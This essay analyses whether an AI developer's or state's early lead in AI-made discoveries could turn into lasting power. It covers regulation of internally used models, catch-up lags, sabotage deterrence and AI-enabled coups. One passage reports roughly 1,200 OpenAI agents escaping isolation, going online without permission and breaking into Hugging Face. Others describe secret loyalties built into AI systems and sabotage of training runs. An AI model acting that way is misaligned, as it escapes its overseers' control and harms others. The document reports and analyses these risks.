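Machine-written publications could block patents too. A developer or a public body could publish enormous numbers of possible molecules, which might then no longer count as new if someone later tried to patent them. A publication generally has this effect only if it explains how to make the molecule in enough detail for a skilled reader, so a bare list of formulas may not be enough. The US patent office asked the public about both problems in April 2024, but its later guidance on inventorship didn't settle either of them.

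### What outsiders can see

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model had been in training for less than two weeks when the company announced the proof. Until then, the public had no way of knowing what the model could do. OpenAI chose to make the announcement, and no law would have required the company to publish the proof.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper examine how American and European rules from 2025 treat AI that companies use internally. They identify three gaps. Some rules are unclear about whether they cover internal systems. Many rely on an assessment at one point in time, although developers keep changing the systems. Regulators also depend on companies for most of what they know about these systems.

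California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, but not when it only starts using one itself. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request those summaries, and the law doesn't require developers to report what a model has discovered. In the European Union, the duties on general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market. The law's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

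A one-off assessment can go out of date while a project is still running. During the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. An assessment from the first day would have described a model that the company was no longer using when it found the proof.

More frequent reports would help, but Kwon and Casper point out that each remedy has drawbacks. Nobody has a good measure of how much a company relies on an internal system, and companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. A detailed report could also reveal trade secrets or help a thief decide what to steal. A narrower rule might require developers to confidentially tell a regulator when an internal model makes a discovery with serious military or security uses. The regulator would still depend on the company to recognise and report the discovery.

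### How many others can search

Researchers can make discoveries with AI without controlling the best model. Buckmaster and Alpöge reached their results on fluids with help from products that anyone could buy, although Bubeck says they also used internal Anthropic models. OpenAI's agents settled a related question with about 100 copies of its new model in some 50 hours, far less than the company used on Navier–Stokes. Clubic reports that when OpenAI claimed ten mathematical advances over the summer, it put the cost of the tokens at only $2,000. A university could pay that amount, although it excludes training and the work of OpenAI's researchers.

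Publication also gives rivals methods to build on. Alpöge and Claude, for example, started their work on the Riemann proof from a method in OpenAI's October papers. OpenAI got credit for its own results by publishing, but it could have kept the method to itself and used it to look for the Riemann proof, a more famous result.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so people can run the model on their own computers. The developer then cannot read their questions or cut off their access, which would remove Buckmaster's worry about Codex. Tangermann reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supports such models, and that President Trump reportedly saw him as the best chance of producing American open-weight models to rival China's. But running a large model thousands of times in parallel still takes a data centre.

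Paid access to an AI model depends on the developer's consent. The developer can raise its prices, refuse questions about viruses or software vulnerabilities, or keep its newest model for its own staff. While it withholds that model, it can try the most promising problems before its customers do. Customers may still do well on questions that nobody at the company has thought to ask, and many overlooked ideas are likely to be found among those questions.

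Fear of being overtaken can also make people more secretive. According to inSüdthüringen, Alessandro Masullo kept his work on the Riemann hypothesis secret because he feared somebody would publish first. He and Brian Conrad had planned to spend another year correcting it, but Alpöge's announcement led them to release it early. If researchers expect any hint to attract 10,000 agents, more of them may hide unfinished work, leaving others with less to build on.

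### Giving public researchers access

Governments could pay for university researchers to use the strongest models. The United States and Britain already have programmes that give academics time on large computers, but computing time does not include access to a developer's unreleased models. A government would have to buy that access or make it a condition of something the developer wants, such as a public contract.

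The $100 million budget would pay for 50 efforts on the scale of Navier–Stokes, at an assumed $2 million each, or 50,000 efforts at the $2,000 that OpenAI quoted in the summer. If the aim is to find overlooked ideas, the money would probably be better spent on many small searches in neglected areas than on a few attempts at famous problems. A committee of experts might still favour popular topics, as biomedical scientists do when they choose experiments, so the programme could award part of its budget by lottery.

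Wider access makes misuse more likely. If each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing a password to someone who does, the yearly chance of at least one incident is about 1 percent with 100 users and about 63 percent with 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented. Most incidents would do little harm, but a model that can design useful proteins may also help someone design dangerous ones, and one bad incident could do more harm than many discoveries do good.

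Access could depend on the subject. Researchers in most areas of mathematics could use the full model with few restrictions, while a biologist might send a question to a secure centre and receive an answer that specialists had checked. This would slow the biologist's work and leave the centre's staff to decide which questions are too dangerous to answer. The centre would also see all the questions, so it would need rules against passing them to the developer or using them for training, and outside auditors who could read the logs.

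## Would an early lead in discoveries last?

The argument's last premise is that whoever makes a discovery first turns it into power before others find, copy or steal it. A four-month lead could matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast everyone is making progress.

### Bostrom's comparison

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the lag between the leading AI project and the next with the length of the takeoff, which is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none will get far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

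Earlier races give some idea of how long a rival usually takes to catch up. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite four months before the United States did, and sent its first man into space 23 days before. The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one.

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one big enough to achieve "complete world domination", a far higher standard than making a fortune or winning a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a lesser lead called "subnuclear dominance". For example, a state might have a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's power grid, while the rival's nuclear weapons still protected it from conquest. To gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", the state would also have to defeat those weapons, perhaps by finding every missile submarine.

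*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) points out that there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, and that a small lead is usually not enough for dominance. But a competitor who watches the leader closely still needs time to switch to the leader's better method.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an early lead would last in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works, after which its AI would improve itself too fast for anyone else to keep up. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could reach the moon.

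Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way. Most progress comes from many small improvements made by many people, and most of these spread to other firms as employees change jobs, competitors take products apart, and firms sell each other better tools. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, but other countries soon copied its machines. Hanson also thought that intelligence depends mostly on knowing many things, which no project could quickly work out alone.

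Leaks can shrink a leader's advantage considerably. Suppose one project does 30 percent of the world's AI research and seven others do 10 percent each. If nothing leaks, the leader advances three times as fast as each rival. If half of every project's advances reach all the others, the leader benefits from 30 + 35 = 65 percent of the world's research and each rival from 10 + 45 = 55 percent, so the leader advances only about 18 percent faster than each rival.

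Hanson similarly doubted, in his review of Bostrom's book, that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group guide to the book. According to the guide, a promising project would attract more money and people, but this happens all the time without any project coming to rival the world.

AI research since then has given each side some support. Several companies have stayed close to one another for years, as Hanson would have expected, but a few large ideas, such as training models to reason at length before answering, have mattered much more than the rest. Automation could also make one company's research effort far larger than that of the whole human research community. This would weaken Hanson's comparison with the rest of the world, though it would not give the company an advantage over a rival that had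 also automated its research.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months behind, and copies nothing. If the amount of research each side's AI can do doubles every four months, the leader's AI can always do twice as much as the rival's.

Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, so that capability equals 1 divided by the time left before some date when the formula reaches infinity. The rival always has four months more to go. If the leader has T months left, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is

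(T + 4) / T = 1 + 4/T.

| Time left before the blow-up date | Ratio with a four-month lag | Ratio with a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 1 month | 5 | 2 |
| 1 week | about 18 | about 5 |
| 1 day | about 123 | about 31 |

The table is an illustration, and nobody knows whether AI will follow such a curve. The bottom rows are the least believable because they require each round of improvement to take almost no time. But the table shows how a lead that hardly matters one year could become overwhelming the next, even if the leader stays the same number of months ahead.

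*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI systems do all AI research, any gap can only widen, so whoever gets there first can make even a small lead insurmountable. The leader's capabilities grow relative to a rival's only if growth is faster than exponential and the rival can't copy the leader.

In Chan and colleagues' central estimates, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months, which gives a less extreme result. A leader four months ahead of its rival would have software a little under twice as good at the start and about 24 times as good by the end.

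A lead can also widen without a blow-up date. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, such as a capability that squares itself every four months, going from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. A rival four months behind would be at 2 when the leader was at 4, and at 16 when the leader was at 256. The leader's advantage would grow from twofold to sixteenfold in eight months and keep growing. Ord expects that automating AI research would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

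Copying shortens the lag, so the ratios in the last column are much smaller. If the rival stole the leader's model a week before the blow-up date, the eighteenfold lead would disappear at once, though the leader would pull ahead again if it had more computers to run the model on.

A bottleneck could also close the gap. Suppose the leader's progress stopped one month before the blow-up date, when it was five times as capable as its rival. Two months after the stop, the leader would be only three times as capable, and after four months the rival would have caught up. If growth instead settled into doubling every month, the leader would stay sixteen times as capable for as long as the doubling continued.

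A large lead in research capacity may produce a much smaller lead in the value of discoveries. If the leader has tried 18 times as many ideas as its rival and the ideas' values follow a power law with an exponent of 2, the leader's best idea is about four times as good as the rival's. If the values follow a bell curve and the rival has tried a million ideas, the leader's best idea is only half a standard deviation better.

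### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, which have held the top score since 2023. Two other sets of measurements cover particular skills, one in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

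| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

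AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. It did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI had found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them. Epoch AI's October figure for the lag is slightly longer, although it used different tests.

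These estimates may understate the lags. The general index puts the average gap at four months, or 8 points, but the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis that compared public benchmarks with private ones, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Developers can train a model only for tests they have seen. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

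All these figures also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the follower is four months behind by the first measure but improves half as fast as the leader did, it will need eight months.

A leading company's nearest competitor can be much closer behind than the best open model. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about 3 points of one another on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping margins of error. That gap is less than three months of progress at the usual pace, and no company was close to a four-month lead over all the others. To gain lasting power from a discovery, a company would first have to stay ahead of these competitors.

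Followers catch up by copying, hiring and learning from the leader's products. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A follower can also train its model on answers from a stronger one, which may cut the computing it needs several-fold. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude.

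But computing power is harder to copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up a tenfold difference through efficiency alone. Even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a new model. The leader could also let only its own staff use its strongest model, to speed up its research and prevent others from learning from the model's answers.

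### From models to discoveries

A lab can be behind in models without being behind in discoveries, because once somebody publishes a proof, everyone has it. Alpöge and Claude took 41 days to get from a method in OpenAI's published papers to the Riemann hypothesis. If OpenAI had kept the method secret, Alpöge and Claude might have found it a week later, or not for years.

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by making more attempts. If the leader's model solves a certain problem in 3 percent of attempts and a follower's model in 0.3 percent, the follower needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The follower may be able to afford them if its model costs less to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for one closed model and 28 cents for an open one released five months later. But extra attempts help the follower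 catch up only if it has chosen the same problem and can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

Choosing where to look may be the hardest part of finding an overlooked idea. A rival that runs its model only on famous problems won't find an idea like the flying shuttle. A leader that searched neglected areas could keep a discovery to itself for much longer than four months, until it used the discovery or someone revealed it.

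Using a discovery often reveals it to others. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A developer that repairs a flaw in public shows everyone else where to look. Rivals can learn from a product or a weapon similarly, and even a rumour that something is possible can be enough to help them, as the Navier–Stokes episode showed.

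Slow steps between a discovery and its use can make a short lead irrelevant or protect it. A drug company that starts an eight-year trial four months early will finish four months early, and by then many others may have similar drugs. But if the leader has already built the only factory that can make a new chip, a rival who learns the design will still need years to build another. A four-month lead could also be enough when a discovery can be used quickly. For example, an army may need only a few weeks to use a new way of breaking into an enemy's computers.

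A lead partly benefits people who want to prevent harm. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get open models with the same abilities.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States did not come to dominate the world in those 49 months, during which the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

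One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs, about nine in 1946 and fifty in 1948, and needed time and specialists to assemble each one. They could have destroyed some Soviet cities but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. Most American leaders also did not want to start another war, though some people outside government were less cautious. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

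The American lead was also less secure than it looked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A developer or government that relies on being two years ahead could also overestimate its lead.

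The bomb, however, was a single discovery that could not help to make further ones. AI that had made one military discovery could make others, including better defences against the rival's eventual copy. A lead of the same length would also matter more if technology moved faster. If progress were ten times faster than usual, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, a five-month lead would be worth as much as the whole American monopoly.

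In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who forecasts AI progress, makes a similar calculation. He thinks a three-year lead could be enough to dominate others if technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, or a lead of about four months if it advanced a hundred times as fast. Either lead would equal about thirty years of progress at the usual pace. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump by one project, but it fails if ideas also leak ten times as fast as they used to. The nuclear case is a warning about leaks, since secrets escaped from the most heavily guarded project of its time while it was still under way.

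### Inventing first or using it most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen mainly by spreading a general technology throughout their economies, and less by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. At the start of the twentieth century, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in electronics. American firms outside electronics then made wider use of computers, and Japan did not catch up.

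Ding explains these outcomes by the number of people who could put a technology to work. A country needs many ordinary engineers, schools to train them and common standards for them to follow more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. If AI is like electricity or machine tools, being first with a discovery will matter less than having firms, hospitals and armies that know how to use it. A country four months behind in AI could end up ahead if it adopted each advance more widely.

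But Ding's cases took decades and depended on training people. AI might do the engineering as well as the inventing, which would remove much of the delay. A country also doesn't need to spread every discovery through its economy to gain from it. A single laboratory could use a new code-breaking method, and its owner might prefer to keep it secret. Ding's argument is strongest for economic power that builds up slowly, and much weaker for a few military discoveries.

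Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about economic power. He asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate stay the same size relative to each other. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the country that starts ahead grows faster and keeps pulling away. According to Forethought's summary, the leader could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

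The hyperbolic formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader has ten years left before its blow-up date and the rest of the world has eleven, so the leader's economy starts 10 percent larger. When the leader has one year left, the rest of the world has two, and the leader's economy is twice as large. When the leader has a hundredth of a year left, it produces 99 percent of world output. By then its economy has grown a thousandfold, and the rest of the world's has grown elevenfold.

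The physical economy would probably stop following that curve long before the end. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, roughly America's share, starts doubling its economy every year, the pace Forethought tentatively estimated for robots building robots. The rest of the world doesn't grow for the first year, then starts doubling at the same rate. The leader's share rises to 40 percent and stays there. To reach 99 percent, it would need a head start of more than eight years. A lead of months in AI could produce a head start that long only if the leader also kept its technology from spreading.

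A reader argued in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that secrets would be easier to keep once AIs do all the research, because no human employee would know the important ones, leaving nobody to bribe or hire away. The reader thought even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world, as long as other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade.

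AI systems may not keep secrets so reliably. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company that can't contain its agents may also struggle to keep its discoveries secret. An early lead also depends on trade. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that rely on Dutch machines, so no country could easily outgrow its suppliers while it still needed them.

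### What rivals might do

Davidson leaves out military intervention, but a country that expected to become powerless might act before that happened. The least dangerous responses are to hire the leader's staff, buy access to its models or form an alliance with others who are behind. A government could also steal the model, or stop selling the leader the chips, energy or minerals it needs. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals could be tempted to attack first, or threaten to, if they thought a modest military lead might become decisive. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

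Hendrycks, who directs a research centre on AI safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that such threats could keep the peace. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

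A rival would begin by spying. It might then corrupt the training data or have hackers quietly insert faults, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary failures of a large training run. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it, because attacking a data centre is much easier than defending one. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence and prevents anyone from getting far ahead.

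To keep that stalemate stable, they want governments to agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to know that nobody is trying to gain a monopoly.

A leader might try to protect its project instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is unrealistic. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still recruit an insider. But the leader would be the first to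 have an AI much better at security than people are, which might make full protection more realistic.

Timing is a more serious problem. A rival who wants to stop an intelligence explosion has to notice it early, and it is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Satellites may show nothing new, because a software explosion needs no new data centres. In Li and colleagues' model, even an observer who sees every new idea may detect the acceleration less than two months before the explosion. A government would have to choose between waiting for good evidence, which may come too late, and acting without it, which may start a war over a project that was never going to work.

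Sabotage also cannot undo a discovery. If a developer's AI has already designed a new weapon, bombing the data centre will slow the next design, but the developer will still have the first. Under MAIM, rivals would therefore have to stop a project before it produced anything decisive, which makes an early and possibly mistaken attack more tempting.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the 1972 treaty on missile defences as a precedent for protecting a stalemate by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to stay largely undefended against the other's missiles, because a good defence might have encouraged its owner to strike first. They signed when each already had thousands of warheads and neither could expect to win a nuclear war. A country four months behind in AI has good reason to want a similar treaty, but a leader that expects its four-month lead to become decisive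 has much less reason to sign.

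## Who would gain power, and who would lose it?

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way in a relationship even against resistance. A discovery therefore gives people power only if they can use it to overcome resistance, for example by defeating an army, outbidding a competitor or winning over voters.

The Riemann proof brought Alpöge and Anthropic prestige but had no immediate practical application. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the hypothesis by assuming it was true, and programmers could rely on it in the same way. The proof doesn't break any encryption, because knowing how evenly the primes are spread doesn't help anyone factor a particular large number. A less famous discovery, such as a cheaper way to make batteries, could bring its owner far more power.

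A discovery can also shift the balance of power in some relationships but not others. If two rival governments both acquire cheap surveillance drones, both gain power over their own citizens, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

### Between states

In the First Opium War, which began in 1839, a British expedition of about 20,000 men defeated China, an empire of some 400 million people, largely because it had steamships and better guns. Britain had built up its technological lead over decades. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could make a modest lead decisive, for example in cyberspace. They argue that states can check one another only as long as none can vastly outthink the others.

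The same research could strengthen defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If each side finds a share s of the flaws, the expected number that the attacker can use is

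10 × s × (1 − s).

That is 0.9 if each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, 2.5 if each finds half, 0.9 again at 90 percent, and only 0.1 at 99 percent. Better search tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, as long as programmers don't introduce new flaws faster than defenders find them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. An army leaves gaps for the enemy to exploit until it is large enough to guard the whole border. They expect this pattern wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Defenders probably can't do that against missiles. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, two missiles out of ten get through on average, and twenty out of a hundred. The ship could not fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.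 Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate.

These results assume that both sides improve together. Suppose instead that each side's program has ten flaws, and that the leader's AI finds 90 percent of the flaws in either program while the rival's finds 10 percent. If each side fixes the flaws it finds in its own program, the leader can expect to have about eight flaws to use against the rival, and the rival can expect to have only 0.1 to use against the leader. Better defences would protect the rival only if it got the new tools before the leader used them.

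*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because each state needs a large arsenal to deter the other and any war is large. If attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. That last result seems unlikely to apply to a weapon that destroys cities.

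Chan and colleagues want countries to share reports of AI incidents, agree on early warning signs, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and negotiate limits that each side can verify. Governments would have to do much of this in advance, because a crisis might leave them little time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a compressed century in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

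### Between developers and governments

A frontier developer might temporarily know more about a government's weaknesses than the government does. For example, the developer's AI might have found flaws in official computer networks or learned which arguments would sway a particular minister. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the best systems could threaten existing institutions, including by using AI to persuade key decision-makers.

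An AI developer has no army, and its data centres are on some government's territory. That government can change the law, withdraw permits, cut off the electricity or send in the police. Even a company with an army may lose to a government. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company had about twice as many soldiers as the British army and ruled much of India. Parliament took over its territories and forces in 1858, after a rebellion in 1857 had nearly ended the company's rule.

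A government would have less control over an AI developer if it came to depend on that developer's systems. Ministers who use one company's AI to collect taxes, defend networks and draft laws cannot easily shut the company down, just as governments in 2008 could not let their largest banks fail. Ministers may also hesitate to punish a developer that keeps their country ahead of a rival state.

A government could instead take the best systems for itself, leaving no independent company able to refuse its requests. Chan and colleagues point out that a badly designed power to slow AI research might let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

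They suggest that governments could require independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as American regulators already have inspectors at nuclear plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip industry spread across several democratic countries, with many parties in each having access to frontier AI. This would make it harder for a company or a president to cut everyone else off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion, partly because a party has more to gain from such an agreement when it doesn't know whether it will win than after it has won.

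### Between rulers and citizens

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and crowds gathered outside. The 190 members who got into the building voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that they all cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one AI system do the officers' work, they will probably all obey or all refuse, because they had the same training. The outcome then depends mostly on the system's training and whose orders it accepts.

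In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risks. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then use in good faith. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that gives them a large advantage over everyone who might stop them. A secret loyalty would be especially hard to detect if it affected the system's behaviour only in rare circumstances, and a system that helps train its successors might pass it on.

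The similarity of the copies can also help prevent coups, because if a developer reliably trains a system to refuse to help with one, every copy will refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, independent audits to check systems for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions, rather than one leader, access to the most capable systems. Chan and colleagues add that governments could publish key information about their own AI systems, require those systems to follow the law, and buy AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. Citizens' groups would also need AI good enough to detect and document abuses.

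AI that follows the law protects citizens only as well as the law does. A ruler who controls the legislature and the courts could make his orders legal, and the AI would then carry them out, whereas a human soldier might still refuse.

Citizens could also lose power without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because institutions cannot run without people. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and extend political rights. If taxes on AI companies funded a government and AI did the work of its officials and police, that government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil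 revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Each step towards this outcome might look sensible. An office that switched to AI could answer people faster and take fewer bribes, and a country that refused to switch might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain existing ones.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, notes that they assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues uninterrupted. Good measurements might give voters a reason to interrupt that progress while they still could.

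It is unclear how much political rights depend on economic usefulness. Most pensioners no longer work and could not fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government gets much of its revenue from oil, and the country is still a democracy, although it was one long before it found oil. Democratic institutions might therefore outlast the need for human work by many years. But pensioners live among people whose work is still needed, and Norway still relies on human soldiers and officials, so neither case shows what would happen if AI did nearly everyone's job.

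### Between owners and workers

Workers have bargaining power because employers need them. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of American output has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, despite the machines invented in that time. Most of those machines needed people to run them, so more machines made workers more valuable.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would end this. They rely on a formula economists use for production with two inputs, in which ρ measures how well one input, here machines, can replace the other, workers. Suppose owners of capital start with a third of all income, and the stock of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. If ρ is −0.5, capital's share of income falls to about 5 percent, because most of the new machines lack people to run them. If ρ is 0.5,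 the share rises to about 83 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as machines continue to multiply. Trammell and Patel think ρ has been negative until now and that sufficiently advanced AI and robots would make it positive.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while people still do some tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If this happened, a government that watched only wages could misjudge where the economy was heading.

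If most income came from capital, income would be distributed like wealth, which is far more unequal than income is now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Many poorer families have most of their savings in a house, which would benefit little from automation, and ordinary savers usually can't invest in private AI companies.

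The wealth gap would keep growing if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. If one fortune grew by 30 percent a year and an equal one by 20 percent, the first would be 55 times as large after fifty years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine underused labour with imported machines and methods.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht observes that the argument involves many questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Labour's share might stay above zero because people prefer to get some services, such as live music or childcare,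 from other people.

Governments could encourage inventions that help workers instead of replacing them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that this becomes more useful at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a certain point the benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. In the paper's framework, an invention's value to workers depends partly on how well it complements their labour and on how much those workers earn relative to others.

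Redistribution could start with the developers' profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. A company might agree because such profits seem unlikely and the promise costs little until they arrive. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made $3 trillion, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for each person on Earth.

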